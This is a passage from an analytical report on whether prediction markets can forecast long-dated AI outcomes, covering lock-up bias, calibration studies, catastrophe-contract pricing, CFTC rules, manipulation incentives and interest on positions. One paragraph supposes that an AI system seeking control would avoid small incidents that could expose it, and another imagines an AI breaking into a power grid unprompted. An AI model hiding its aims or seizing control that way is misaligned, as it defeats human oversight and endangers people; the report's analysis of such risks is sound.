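Accuracy at different distances from closing is also hard to compare because the mix of questions changes. Hourly cryptocurrency contracts have no prices from six months earlier, while election contracts often do, so comparing all prices one day out with all prices 200 days out is partly a comparison of cryptocurrency with politics. Averages can mislead even within politics. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that political prices as a whole looked close to calibrated one to three hours before closing, but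 this average hid Electoral College prices that were much too close to 50 cents and prices on some other political subjects that were too extreme.

A better test is to follow the same contracts over time and check, at each distance from resolution, how often those at a given price paid out. This keeps the mix of questions constant, and a well-calibrated market passes even if traders know little. But the test can't prove that lock-up caused any bias it finds. Page and Clemen describe psychological research in which people start by giving every listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little. Traders with little information would presumably stay closer to that starting point, which would overprice long shots far from resolution even if no money were locked up.

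Several 2026 studies track markets in roughly this way, though over short periods. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) observed 120 markets at three stages, the first a fifth of the way through each market's life, and found that prices became steadily more informative.

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) compared prices for 679 Polymarket markets seven days and one day before they resolved. In the 515 markets that were already well priced at seven days, the average error fell from about 3 percentage points to less than 2. Another 19 popular markets, which had 22% of the trading volume, were badly wrong at seven days, and their average error fell from 55 points to 29. Some improvement was likely in those 19 because they were chosen for their large errors.

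*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) came closer to the right test by measuring bias at several times before resolution in one kind of market, on a day's highest temperature. Long shots were overpriced mainly at the more distant horizons. In the last 12 hours, favourites were overpriced by nearly ten times as much as long shots. Locking up money in these short-lived markets costs very little, so distant long shots can evidently be too expensive for other reasons.

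### Whether an event will happen, and when

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), the largest of the 2026 studies, used all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September to examine how well prices predicted events that happened. The study identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes. One day before the first public report of each event, the price was at least 50 cents for only 56% of them. Prices favored the correct outcome for all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions in the study.

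Polymarket has advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it is on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of its Yes/No markets resolve No, so someone who always predicted No would be right about three-quarters of the time without ever warning of an event.

The 56% figure shows that people who wait for a price above 50 cents before preparing will often be too late. It doesn't prove that the prices were wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated market that prices strikes at 30 cents will "miss" every one that occurs.

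Fan and colleagues also looked at questions that Polymarket lists with several deadlines. A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders gave a 20% chance of a strike by the end of February, 63% by the end of March and 75% by the end of the year. They thought a strike was likely but didn't expect it so soon. Across 282 such sets of contracts, about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest whether it would happen.

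Prices of contracts on AI milestones can be hard to interpret because much of the disagreement is about dates. A price of 46 cents on AGI before 2030 might mean that traders doubt it will ever arrive, or that they are confident it will come in the early 2030s. Prices for later deadlines would help to distinguish the two, but those contracts would lock up money for longer.

### Did lock-up hide democratic decline?

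*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the stability of forecasts about US democracy to lock-up. Over five months, the median forecast on the nine questions it tracked moved by 3 percentage points. The post contrasts this with a 14-point fall, on a 100-point scale, in political scientists' ratings of American democracy in surveys by the research group Bright Line Watch.

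| Question | Site | 8 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump wins the 2028 election | Polymarket | 3% | 2% |
| Trump keeps executive power past 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| *The Economist* stops classing the US as a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | 17% |
| Second US civil war before 2031 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| US civil war before 2030 | Manifold | 13% | 8% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | Manifold | 15% | 18% |
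| Trump attempts a third term (older question) | Manifold | 23% | 20% |
| Trump's second term ends democracy "as we know it" | Manifold | 26% | 23% |
| US still a liberal democracy when Trump's term ends | Manifold | 69% | 40% |

Only the first of these forecasts comes from a market with real money at stake. A commenter pointed out that Manifold had long lent its play money to users, which makes a long wait less of a drawback. Metaculus users stake nothing, so lock-up can't explain why two of the three Metaculus forecasts didn't move and the third moved in the opposite direction to the experts' ratings.

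A more basic problem with the comparison is that the experts' ratings fell between November 2024 and April 2025, months before the first forecast in the table. Forecasters could have accounted for all of that bad news by October. The same commenter also objected that a change in a rating out of 100 can't be compared with a change in a probability.

Lock-up would also have made all these forecasts look too pessimistic about democracy, whereas the post argues that they were too optimistic. Lock-up pushes prices towards 50%, and in October all eight bad outcomes were below 50% and the one good outcome was above it.

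None of this shows that the forecasts were right. All nine questions were still open in March, and a forecast can stay the same because forecasters aren't paying attention or because nothing unexpected has happened.

Comparing a site that requires stakes with one that doesn't is still a promising way to look for the effects of lock-up if the questions match, but the two civil war questions differ somewhat. Manifold gave the higher probability despite its earlier deadline, as we would expect if tying up play money raised the prices of long shots. But the Metaculus question required at least 500 combat deaths within six months, after a president had invoked the Insurrection Act, and those conditions could easily account for the gap.

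### No evidence beyond 649 days

The longest-running market in Page and Clemen's data lasted 649 days, and the average was 205. Among the other large studies, Gebele and Matthes put everything more than 180 days from settlement into one group, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* did the same for everything beyond a month, and Bürgi and colleagues stopped at ten days. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 had about 1,300 days left in June 2026, twice as long as the longest market in any of these samples.

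We can't safely extend the measured discount to four years. Gebele and Matthes found that the yearly return traders required was high in the last few days before a market resolved, levelled off at around 20 days and then rose again, with a hump at 230 to 260 days. Nobody has measured that return at four years.

None of the studies reports a separate result for AI. Intrade's markets were mainly on sport, politics and popular events such as the Academy Awards. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* had no AI category for either exchange, and it put Polymarket's technology launches in a large "other" group outside its main comparison. The Asterisk census found only some dozens of useful AI contracts. Even if 50 independent AI contracts had settled after trading at 10 cents, a calibrated market could easily have produced anything from one payout to nine (2% to 18%), so the results would be only a rough test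 of accuracy.

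## Can anyone profit from a correct bet on an AI catastrophe?

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction before 2030. If that happens, nobody who bought Yes will be alive to collect. Even a trader who put the chance of extinction at 90% would have no financial reason to hold Yes until settlement, so the price can't measure how likely traders think extinction is.

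A Yes buyer could still profit by selling to someone more frightened, but whoever owns the contract last can never collect. Traders would therefore be betting on one another's behaviour, as with the contracts on the Second Coming. A No contract pays $1 in every future where anyone is left to receive it, so it resembles a savings bond. If the exchange pays no interest, traders' reluctance to tie up money in No contracts could still keep Yes at 14 cents with four years to go, even though Yes will never pay anyone who keeps it.

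### What a dollar is worth after a disaster

People could survive a lesser disaster and collect their winnings, but the money may be worth less to them than it would be in an ordinary year. Let *m* be the value of a dollar if the event happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. If so little were left to buy that an extra dollar did people a tenth as much good, *m* would be 0.1.

Suppose a trader believes the event has probability *q* and can buy Yes at price *p*. We can ignore interest for now and assume the stake is small. If the event happens, the trader gains 1 − *p* dollars, each worth *m*. If it doesn't, the trader loses *p* dollars, each worth 1. The trader breaks even when

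*q* × *m* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*) × *p*

Solving for the price gives

*p* = *qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

If every trader thought the disaster had a 10% chance of happening (*q* = 0.1) and that money would then lose nine-tenths of its value to them (*m* = 0.1), the price would be 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1 cents. Reading that price as a probability would understate the traders' estimate of the risk by a factor of about nine.

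The table shows how much depends on *m*. The last column reverses the calculation, starting from a price of 5 cents.

| Value of a dollar if the event happens (*m*) | Price if traders believe 10% | Belief that would produce a price of 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cents | None |
| 0.1 | 1.1 cents | 34.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 cents | 9.5% |
| 1 | 10 cents | 5% |
| 2 | 18.2 cents | 2.6% |
| 5 | 35.7 cents | 1.0% |

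Nobody can look up *m* for an AI catastrophe, so a price of 5 cents is compatible with very different beliefs. The price can also fall when traders start to expect a worse disaster. If they still put the chance at 10% but *m* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because they expect more damage, the price drops from 5.3 cents to 1.1 cents, which would look as though the danger had receded.

The exchange may also stop working, since Kalshi needs banks and courts, and Polymarket needs a functioning blockchain and people to judge the outcome. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the exchange can't pay after the disaster. A Yes buyer with *q* at 10% and *m* at 0.1 now breaks even if Yes costs about 0.55 cents. A No buyer with the same *q* and *m* still needs Yes to cost more than 1.1 cents, because they lose in the disaster whether or not the exchange survives. Neither will trade at prices between 0.55 and 1.1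 cents.

Lock-up distorts the price in the opposite direction. We can account for it by using the adjusted price of 1.1% instead of the trader's belief in the no-trade formula. With four years to go and bonds paying 4%, this trader would not trade at any price from 0.9 to 15.5 cents. The two distortions could cancel and leave the price at 10 cents, but nobody could tell that from the price.

### When people buy the contract as insurance

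For many smaller disasters, *m* is greater than 1. A hospital that has just paid to recover from a ruinous cyberattack needs an extra dollar more than it did before. With the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, so *m* is 2 for someone who would lose half their wealth in the disaster. If that person thought the disaster had a 10% chance of happening, they would pay up to 18.2 cents for Yes. At that price they would expect to lose money, as most people do on fire insurance.

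*Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities*, a post on a financial newsletter, describes investors who agree on the probability of an election result but own shares that would do better under one candidate. Some buy contracts on the other candidate as protection, which pushes the market-friendly candidate's price below the true probability. The gap grows when investors become more cautious, own more shares or expect a more volatile market. By the same logic, investors with large holdings in AI companies might buy contracts on an AI disaster, and a stock market scare could raise the price of those contracts without anyone learning anything about AI.

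Outsiders can correct this distortion if the disaster would be local. If a cyberattack would hurt only German hospitals, traders elsewhere have an *m* close to 1 and can sell the hospitals protection at close to the true odds. But if a disaster would make nearly everyone poorer, few people could sell protection cheaply.

### A boom that makes everyone rich

Good outcomes from AI can distort prices too. Suppose a contract pays if AI causes an economic boom that traders expect to make them ten times richer. With logarithmic utility, *m* is 0.1, the same as in the disaster that left little to buy. If the boom has a 10% chance, the contract would therefore also trade at 1.1 cents.

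Some people might lose their jobs in the boom. Suppose a worker expects to be half as rich if it happens, while an investor in AI companies expects to be ten times richer, and both put its chance at 10%. The worker will pay up to 18.2 cents for Yes, and the investor will sell it for anything above 1.1 cents. They could trade at any price in between, even though their forecasts are the same. Wealthier traders can sell more contracts, so the price would probably be closer to 1 cent than to 18.

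One real bet covers both good and bad outcomes from AI. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects drastic economic change but isn't sure whether it will be good or bad. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that at least one of several conditions held in some year up to the end of 2044. One condition is that world output is at least four times a baseline. If Karnofsky's own wealth also quadrupled, the $5,000 would matter to him about as much as $1,250 would in an unchanged economy. In a famine, it might matter far more than $5,000 does now, or he might be unable to buy anything with it. If an exchange listed this bet, its single price would cover futures with opposite values of *m*, so no single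 correction could recover the probability.

### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures* describes a way to bet on the end of the world that the economist Garett Jones published in 2012. If Alice thinks the world will end within a year and Bob doesn't, Bob pays Alice now, so she can spend the money while the world still exists. If the world survives the year, she pays him back more than he gave her.

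In January 2017 Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 straight away, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" (AI that doesn't share human aims) has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the bet, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

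The 13-year wait makes the terms quite different from the even odds they appear to be. If Caplan could have earned 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129 in 2017 money. The bet's expected payout exceeds that if his chance of receiving the $200 is above 65%, so he should accept if he puts the risk of doom below 35%. If he could have earned 4% above inflation, the limit drops to 17%. The reverse holds for Yudkowsky, who gains if he thinks the risk is above the limit. Anyone inferring their beliefs from the bet therefore has to know what interest rate each had in mind.

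These limits also assume that Yudkowsky will pay if the world survives. If there is a 10% chance that he won't, the 35% limit falls to 28%. Caplan was willing to trust someone he knew with $100, but it would be much harder to trust strangers with large sums.

In effect, Caplan made an unsecured loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. No lender can collect after the end of the world, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate doesn't need to find an optimist. Some economists look for expectations about AI in bond yields for a similar reason. Demand for such bets also seems small. Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colburn did.

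Kalshi and Polymarket can't easily copy the arrangement because they hold the full payout until a contract settles. Suppose an exchange passed Caplan's $100 to Yudkowsky but required him to deposit the $200 he might owe. He would immediately be $100 poorer and would get the deposit back only if the world had ended. For him to have money to spend, the exchange would have to waive the deposit and trust him to pay years later, which would require it to check his credit and cover the loss if he defaulted.

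An exchange could accept a claim on a bettor's house instead of cash, since the bettor could go on living there, but the exchange would then be running a mortgage business. US regulation has been moving towards the simpler model of full collateral. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the CFTC approved a separate data-reporting framework for certain fully collateralised event contracts.

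### Disasters that traders would survive

An exchange could instead list events that are serious but leave money and markets intact. If an AI accident did $10 billion of damage, a dollar would be worth almost the same to most traders, so *m* would be close to 1. The exchange could pay the winners, and people would have a reason to correct the price. But it would be hard to infer the probability of something far worse from that price.

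An exchange might list contracts at several damage thresholds and extrapolate from their prices to larger losses. Suppose traders give a 20% chance of an AI incident costing at least $1 billion and a 5% chance of one costing at least $10 billion. If the chance keeps falling by a factor of four with each tenfold increase in damage, the chance of a $1 trillion incident is about 0.3%. But long shots tend to be overpriced. If the true chance at $10 billion were 3% instead of 5%, the same method would give less than 0.1% for $1 trillion.

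The pattern may also not hold for the worst cases. Damage from software faults might follow a regular curve, but an AI system trying to take control would have reason to avoid smaller incidents that could expose it. In that case, a low market price on such incidents would not show that the risk of a takeover was low.

When the price of a contract on a $10 billion incident rises, the risk of an extreme disaster could be rising or falling. Suppose the chance of an extreme disaster is 2% if the incident happens first and 0.5% if it doesn't. If the contract's price doubles from 30 cents to 60, the extreme risk rises from 0.95% to 1.4%. But a costly incident might frighten governments into imposing strict controls. If the chance of an extreme disaster is instead 0.5% after an incident and 2% without one, the same price increase means that the extreme risk has fallen from 1.55% to 1.1%.

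Where the law requires developers to report serious incidents, an exchange could list contracts on the number of reports. These would be easy to settle if the government published a count. But the count would depend on how many people use AI, how carefully developers look for problems and how they interpret "serious". A company that improved its monitoring might report more incidents even as its systems became safer.

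Emergency government action, such as an order to take a model offline, is also easy to verify. Polymarket has already listed a similar contract, on whether the US would remove another Anthropic model. But officials might give such an order because of a real danger, a trade dispute or a quarrel with the company, and they might fail to act on a danger that was hard to see. Traders could therefore predict officials' decisions very well and still tell us little about AI.

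### What US law allows

These contracts must also be legal. Under the statute quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, the CFTC may bar an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule.

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on how it will use this power. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) contrasts it with a 2024 proposal that would have prohibited every contract on the listed activities. The CFTC withdrew that proposal in February 2026.

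The new rule requires the CFTC to review contracts case by case, but few contracts on violence are likely to pass. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects to find contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest "in the overwhelming majority of cases". The exchange can respond to objections and propose changes. The contract may stay listed if the CFTC issues no order within the 90-day review or any extension the exchange accepts.

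The CFTC classifies a contract by the event that settles it. Its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to the rule, gives an example close to AI risk: a cyberattack by a state-sponsored or politically motivated group that shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than 24 hours. The CFTC classed a contract on that event as terrorism. A contract on airport security officials introducing stricter screening would not be classed this way, even if they were responding to terrorism, because it would settle on a lawful government decision.

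As the CFTC explained it in June, the rule applies even to vaguely worded contracts. A contract on whether Nicolás Maduro would leave office counted as involving assassination, because he could leave office by being killed. The exchange could avoid this by listing which kinds of departure would count, such as resignation or electoral defeat. Similarly, a contract on whether AI causes $10 billion of damage could pay out after a terrorist attack, so an exchange would have to exclude attacks.

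If the CFTC applies the final rule in line with its June explanations, it would probably treat AI contracts as follows.

| Event that settles the contract | Could the CFTC bar it under this power? | Connection to extreme AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| A politically motivated group uses AI to shut down a power grid | Yes, as terrorism | Fairly close for risks from misuse |
| AI causes $10 billion of damage in any way | Probably, because an attack could trigger payment | Moderate |
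| An AI malfunction causes $10 billion of damage, with attacks and crimes excluded | Probably not | Moderate, but omits misuse |
| Developers file more than ten serious incident reports in a year | Probably not | Loose |
| A government orders a developer to take a model offline | Probably not | Loose |

An AI system that broke into a power grid without anyone's instruction would be hard to classify. The June proposal describes terrorism as involving coercion or intimidation and some connection to political or social groups or ideologies, which might not fit a machine acting on its own. The break-in could still count as unlawful activity, but criminal law normally requires a person who intended the act. This is one of the cases AI safety researchers worry about most, and an exchange would have to list a contract on it without knowing how the CFTC would treat it.

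For contracts it does review, the CFTC proposed to count it in a contract's favour if it is useful for insurance or business decisions, or if banning it would probably drive trading to less regulated exchanges abroad. Unclear resolution criteria would count against a contract. It would also count against a contract if only a few insiders know anything useful and the law forbids them to trade, which could be true of a contract on a hidden flaw in one company's model.

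A commercial exchange may not think a contract on AI risk is worth defending legally. Polymarket had earned only $71 in fees from its AGI contract by June, which wouldn't pay a lawyer to defend a similar contract for 90 days.

### Would these contracts reward people who cause harm?

Someone who buys Yes on a disaster profits if it happens, and so might help to cause it. In its proposal, the CFTC also warns that contracts on intelligence activities could tempt people with security clearances to sell secrets, and could lead foreign intelligence services to target them. Employees of AI companies might similarly be tempted to trade on their knowledge of a dangerous flaw instead of reporting it.

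The potential winnings from a bet on a large disaster are small compared with what it would take to cause one. In the earlier example of a thin order book, a disaster would turn the buyer's $2,000 into $20,000, which is too little to finance an attack on a power grid. Someone who planned to cripple a large AI company could make far more by betting against its shares, which trade in much larger amounts. Regulated exchanges also keep records that would help investigators find anyone who bought heavily before an attack. A contract on human extinction gives no one a financial motive to cause it, because no one could collect the winnings.

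This reply is much weaker for the smaller events that exchanges might list as substitutes. Suppose a contract asks whether a company will report a serious AI incident this quarter, and Yes costs 20 cents. An employee who could buy 50,000 contracts at that price would spend $10,000 and make a $40,000 profit by causing an incident, perhaps by switching off a safeguard for an afternoon. An exchange could reduce the temptation by limiting how much each person may hold, barring employees, and counting incidents across the whole industry so that one extra incident would rarely decide the outcome.

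The market is meant to reward people who *foresee* harm, provided they get their information honestly. Federal rules already prohibit trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, so an employee who trades on a flaw found at work may be breaking the law. An independent researcher who finds the same flaw by testing a public model may have no such duty. They could buy Yes and wait for the disaster, or make money sooner by publishing the evidence and selling when the price rises. Investors who bet against a company's shares often publish evidence of fraud for the same reason. This strategy would work only if enough people were trading the contract for the researcher to buy and sell a worthwhile amount.

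## Does paying interest on open positions repair long-dated prices?

People are reluctant to bet on a distant AI danger if their money earns nothing until the contract settles. Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest. Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket has paid 4% a year on selected long-dated contracts since September 2025. Interest can remove most of the price distortion when traders would otherwise hold bonds, but it does much less when they expect higher returns elsewhere.

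### What the exchanges pay

Kalshi announced in *Great deal. Bad graphic design* that it would pay 4.05% a year on cash and open positions, with the rate tied to the Federal Reserve's. By December 2026, the rate was 3.50%. Positions on any subject qualify, including Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI. Customers must be in the US or its territories and keep an average monthly balance of at least $250 in cash and positions, so someone whose whole account is a $100 bet on AGI earns nothing.

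Kalshi can probably cover the interest it pays with what it earns on the collateral. Each Yes-No pair is backed by $1, so paying 3.5% on both sides costs about 3.5 cents a year. If Kalshi earned 4% on that dollar, it would keep half a cent a year. On 100 pairs held for four years, that comes to $2, compared with the $1.75 fee for trading 100 contracts at 50 cents. Kalshi may therefore earn more from long-dated contracts than the fees alone.

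Kalshi sometimes pays more to attract trading. It offers 7% on perpetual futures positions to customers who hold at least one of eight listed products, such as Bitcoin or gold. The offer ends when total payouts reach $7 million. Kalshi has no equivalent offer for long-dated event contracts.

Polymarket's scheme is narrower. Its *What are we doing?* says the 4% "holding reward" is meant to keep long-term prices accurate and that the company pays it from its own treasury. The company can change the rate or cap the payments at any time. As of March 2026, 13 events qualified, all political and none about AI: four on the 2028 US elections, three on the 2026 midterms, five on whether a national leader would leave office before 2027, and one on a ceasefire in Ukraine.

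Paying a holding reward on an AI contract would cost little in absolute terms but a lot compared with what the contract earns. If traders had $10,000 locked up in Polymarket's AGI contract, a 4% reward would cost $400 a year, while the contract had brought in $71 in fees by June.

Polymarket's new collateral token doesn't change this. Since 28 April 2026, the exchange has used pUSD, which is backed by USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Polymarket describes pUSD as a claim on USDC that customers can withdraw, and doesn't mention paying interest to holders.

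### How far interest narrows the no-trade band

Suppose the exchange pays a fixed yearly rate *i* on a trader's stake, whether the contract wins or loses. A trader who buys No at 1 − *p* then receives (1 − *p*) × [(1 + *i*)ᵀ − 1] in interest, plus an average payout of 1 − *q*. To beat an investment that returns *r* a year, the price of Yes must satisfy

*p* > 1 − (1 − *q*) / [(1 + *r*)ᵀ − (1 + *i*)ᵀ + 1]

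If *i* is zero, the formula gives the same limit as before. The table applies it to the earlier example of a trader who believes a harm has a 2% chance of happening within four years.

| Interest on positions | Band if money earns 4% a year elsewhere | Band if it earns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% to 16.2% | 1.4% to 33.1% |
| 3.25% (Kalshi, February 2026) | 1.9% to 5.2% | 1.5% to 26.2% |
| 3.50% (Kalshi, December 2026) | 2.0% to 4.1% | 1.5% to 25.6% |
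| 4% (Polymarket's selected events) | 2.0% only | 1.5% to 24.3% |

Interest works so well in the middle column because, at 3.5%, it raises the value of a Yes-No pair, which costs $1, from 85.5 cents to 98.1 cents. No buyers, who need the interest, also receive most of it because they put up most of the money.

For a trader who requires a 10% annual return, Kalshi's interest only lowers the top of the band from 33% to about 26%. Lowering the top to 5% would require Kalshi to pay about 9.4% a year. On $500,000 held in its AGI contracts, the extra 5.9 percentage points would cost roughly $30,000 a year, though such a high rate would soon attract more money.

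The last column may be too pessimistic for some investors. A No contract with a 98% chance of paying out is much safer than shares, so an investor who owns both shares and bonds could sell some bonds to buy it. For that investor, 4% is the relevant return. But skilled traders can often find more profitable short-term bets.

Kalshi's rate can also change while a trader waits, whereas the yield on a four-year bond is fixed at purchase. If Kalshi's rate averaged 2% over the four years, the top of the band would be 9.9% for a trader who could have earned 4% on a bond.

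### A simulation with artificial traders

Few real contracts can test these predictions yet. A four-year contract listed on the day Kalshi's scheme began won't settle until October 2028. Real data also mix the effect of waiting with the effect of knowing less about distant events. Maresca avoided both problems by simulating markets in which ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, received equally good information whether the event was four days or two years away.

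Each trader started with $10,000. The prompts gave five of them a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%, and each trader saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability. For example, a trader who saw 12 successes estimated the chance at about 6.4%. All ten then traded for ten rounds through an order book like Kalshi's.

After the last round, traders could invest their remaining cash. In the two-year markets, they could choose a safe investment with a guaranteed return of 8% or a risky one with an expected return of 20%. In the four-day markets, both returns were close to zero. Half the markets paid interest on contracts at the same rate as the safe investment. Maresca ran 400 sessions, 100 for each combination of waiting time and interest.

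| Average result | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between final price and true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Gap between final price and traders' average belief | 1.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 74% | 62% |
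| Total trading | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |
| Final spread | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |

Before rounding, the two-year wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error in the final price, and paying interest reduced that increase by about 83%, to 0.12 points. The gap between prices and traders' own beliefs changed by similar amounts. This suggests traders in the two-year markets without interest had noticed the mispricing but didn't think it was worth correcting.

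The 83% figure is much less certain than it looks. Judging by the reported significance level, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. Maresca also repeated the analysis using the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers instead of the last trade price. With midpoints, neither the longer wait nor interest had a statistically significant effect on final prices in the main analysis. There is still some evidence of a benefit, because midpoints in the two-year markets were more accurate with interest than without it when averaged over all ten rounds.

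Interest had a far clearer effect on participation, raising the share of wealth committed to two-year contracts from 17% to 62%, even though the risky investment had an expected return of 20%. Maresca suggests this extra money could make long-dated markets harder to manipulate. That may be true, but the simulation didn't test it, and interest barely narrowed the final spread. Money committed to existing contracts doesn't stop someone from moving the price unless traders also post offers in the order book.

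### Would people behave like these traders?

Maresca argues that language models are suitable for this test because avoiding poor investments requires only ordinary financial reasoning. But some simulated traders made choices that are hard to explain this way. In the session that Maresca reproduces, one trader finished with 35% of its wealth in Yes contracts, holding 56,257 of them at 6 cents each. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model of cautious traders, a trader would want that many only if it put the event's chance at about 39%. A trader who had seen 200 draws at a true probability of 5% would have had no reason to put the chance that high.

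The markets without interest are also puzzling. If Yes cost 5 cents, a No buyer paid 95 cents and could gain at most 5.3% over two years, while the safe investment guaranteed 8%. Anyone who held No to the end at that price made a mistake or failed to sell in time. Yet final prices were only 2.8 points from the truth on average, and traders still had 17% of their wealth in contracts. People who compared returns more carefully might have left prices further from the truth, so the 0.72 points could understate both the harm from lock-up and the benefit of interest.

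Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk because they had put most or all of their money in the outside investments during trial runs. Including them would presumably have lowered the 62% participation figure. Each trader also had only one event to bet on, whereas a Kalshi customer can instead choose a football match that settles tonight.

Two years is still short for a question about AI in the 2030s. The traders in the simulation also had unusually good evidence, because no real trader can observe 200 random draws from the probability of an AI catastrophe. The simulation left out people frightened by the news, people betting for fun, and companies trying to influence the price. A useful next experiment would be to deliberately distort a price, as Rasooly and Rozzi did on Manifold, and measure whether it recovers faster when the exchange pays interest.

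### Kalshi's near-certain prices are closer to $1

Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion. Gebele and Matthes compared the highest near-certain prices on Kalshi and Polymarket at each number of weeks before a market's scheduled end. Kalshi's were closer to $1 at most time horizons, and they fell less as the horizon grew. Interest would produce this pattern, because a trader who earns interest while waiting needs a smaller discount on a contract that is almost sure to pay.

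But Kalshi and Polymarket also differ in their customers, fees, subjects and methods of settling contracts, so Gebele and Matthes treat the comparison as suggestive and don't claim that interest caused the difference.

Polymarket's prices before and after the reward began in September 2025 are hard to compare because the later contracts had less time left. The contracts that Gebele and Matthes used to estimate traders' required return had a median of about 144 days left before the November 2024 US election, and about 38.5 days after the reward began. Over 38.5 days, 4% interest on a $1 contract comes to only 0.4 cents, so these data can't show much about contracts lasting several years.

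Paying interest doesn't seem to have created much demand for useful contracts. Kalshi began paying it in October 2024, but according to the Asterisk census, trading in useful contracts on the two exchanges has been roughly flat since late 2024. Most contracts settle too soon for interest to matter much, so the flat trading isn't evidence that interest fails on long-dated ones. It does suggest that making contracts cheaper to hold won't attract people who don't care about the question.

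### Converting No contracts in multi-outcome events

Polymarket's other remedy is to release collateral early in events with several possible outcomes. Suppose it lists an event on who will be first to announce AGI by the end of 2030, and Yes contracts cost 10 cents for OpenAI, 8 cents for Google and 82 cents for "anyone else or nobody". A trader who doubts that either company will be first buys No on OpenAI for 90 cents and No on Google for 92 cents, spending $1.82.

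| Outcome | No on OpenAI pays | No on Google pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Google | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Anyone else or nobody | $1 | $1 | $2 |

The two contracts always pay at least $1 between them, so Polymarket lets the trader convert them into $1 in cash and a Yes contract on the third outcome, which leaves only 82 cents locked up. More generally, No contracts on *m* outcomes are equivalent to *m* − 1 dollars plus Yes contracts on all the other outcomes.

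Gebele and Matthes worked out how this should affect prices. Suppose an event has *n* outcomes and traders have nearly ruled out all but one. If waiting would take *d* cents off the price of an ordinary near-certain contract, it should take only about *d* / (*n* − 1) cents off each No contract in this event. For a four-year wait at a 4% annual discount rate, with no interest paid on positions, *d* is 14.5 cents. Each No contract would then lose about 7.3 cents with three outcomes and 2.1 cents with eight.

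Gebele and Matthes found this pattern in Polymarket's prices. Near-certain contracts in convertible events were closer to $1 than ordinary contracts across most time horizons, and those in events with six to eight outcomes were generally closer than those in events with three to five. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with Kalshi because all the contracts are from the same exchange and the theory predicts the order of the prices.

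Still, conversion doesn't remove the distortion from the total risk. If a market divides an AI harm into seven types, with "no harm" as the eighth outcome, each type might be overpriced by only about 2 cents, but together the seven would still be overpriced by about the original 14 cents. The method is more useful when readers want to compare outcomes, such as which company will reach a milestone first.

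Gebele and Matthes point out that conversion also makes it unnecessary to pay interest on convertible events if the aim is to offset the cost of locking up traders' money. In March 2026, Polymarket was paying interest on the 2028 presidential election and both parties' nominations, which have long lists of candidates. The interest would improve accuracy more in a simple Yes/No contract, where conversion can't release any of traders' money.

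### Interest for people who aren't forecasting

Polymarket pays the reward on both Yes and No contracts, so a trader can buy $10,000 worth of Yes-No pairs and earn about $400 a year without predicting anything. In Polymarket's example calculation, a customer holds 30,000 Yes contracts at 53 cents and 10,000 No contracts at 45 cents. The 10,000 pairs in that position earn 48% of the customer's reward.

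Polymarket could pay interest only on contracts that a trader hasn't matched with the opposite side, but a trader could avoid that rule by holding Yes in one account and No in another. Kalshi has less of a problem because it pays the same rate on cash, so customers gain nothing by turning their cash into pairs of Yes and No contracts.

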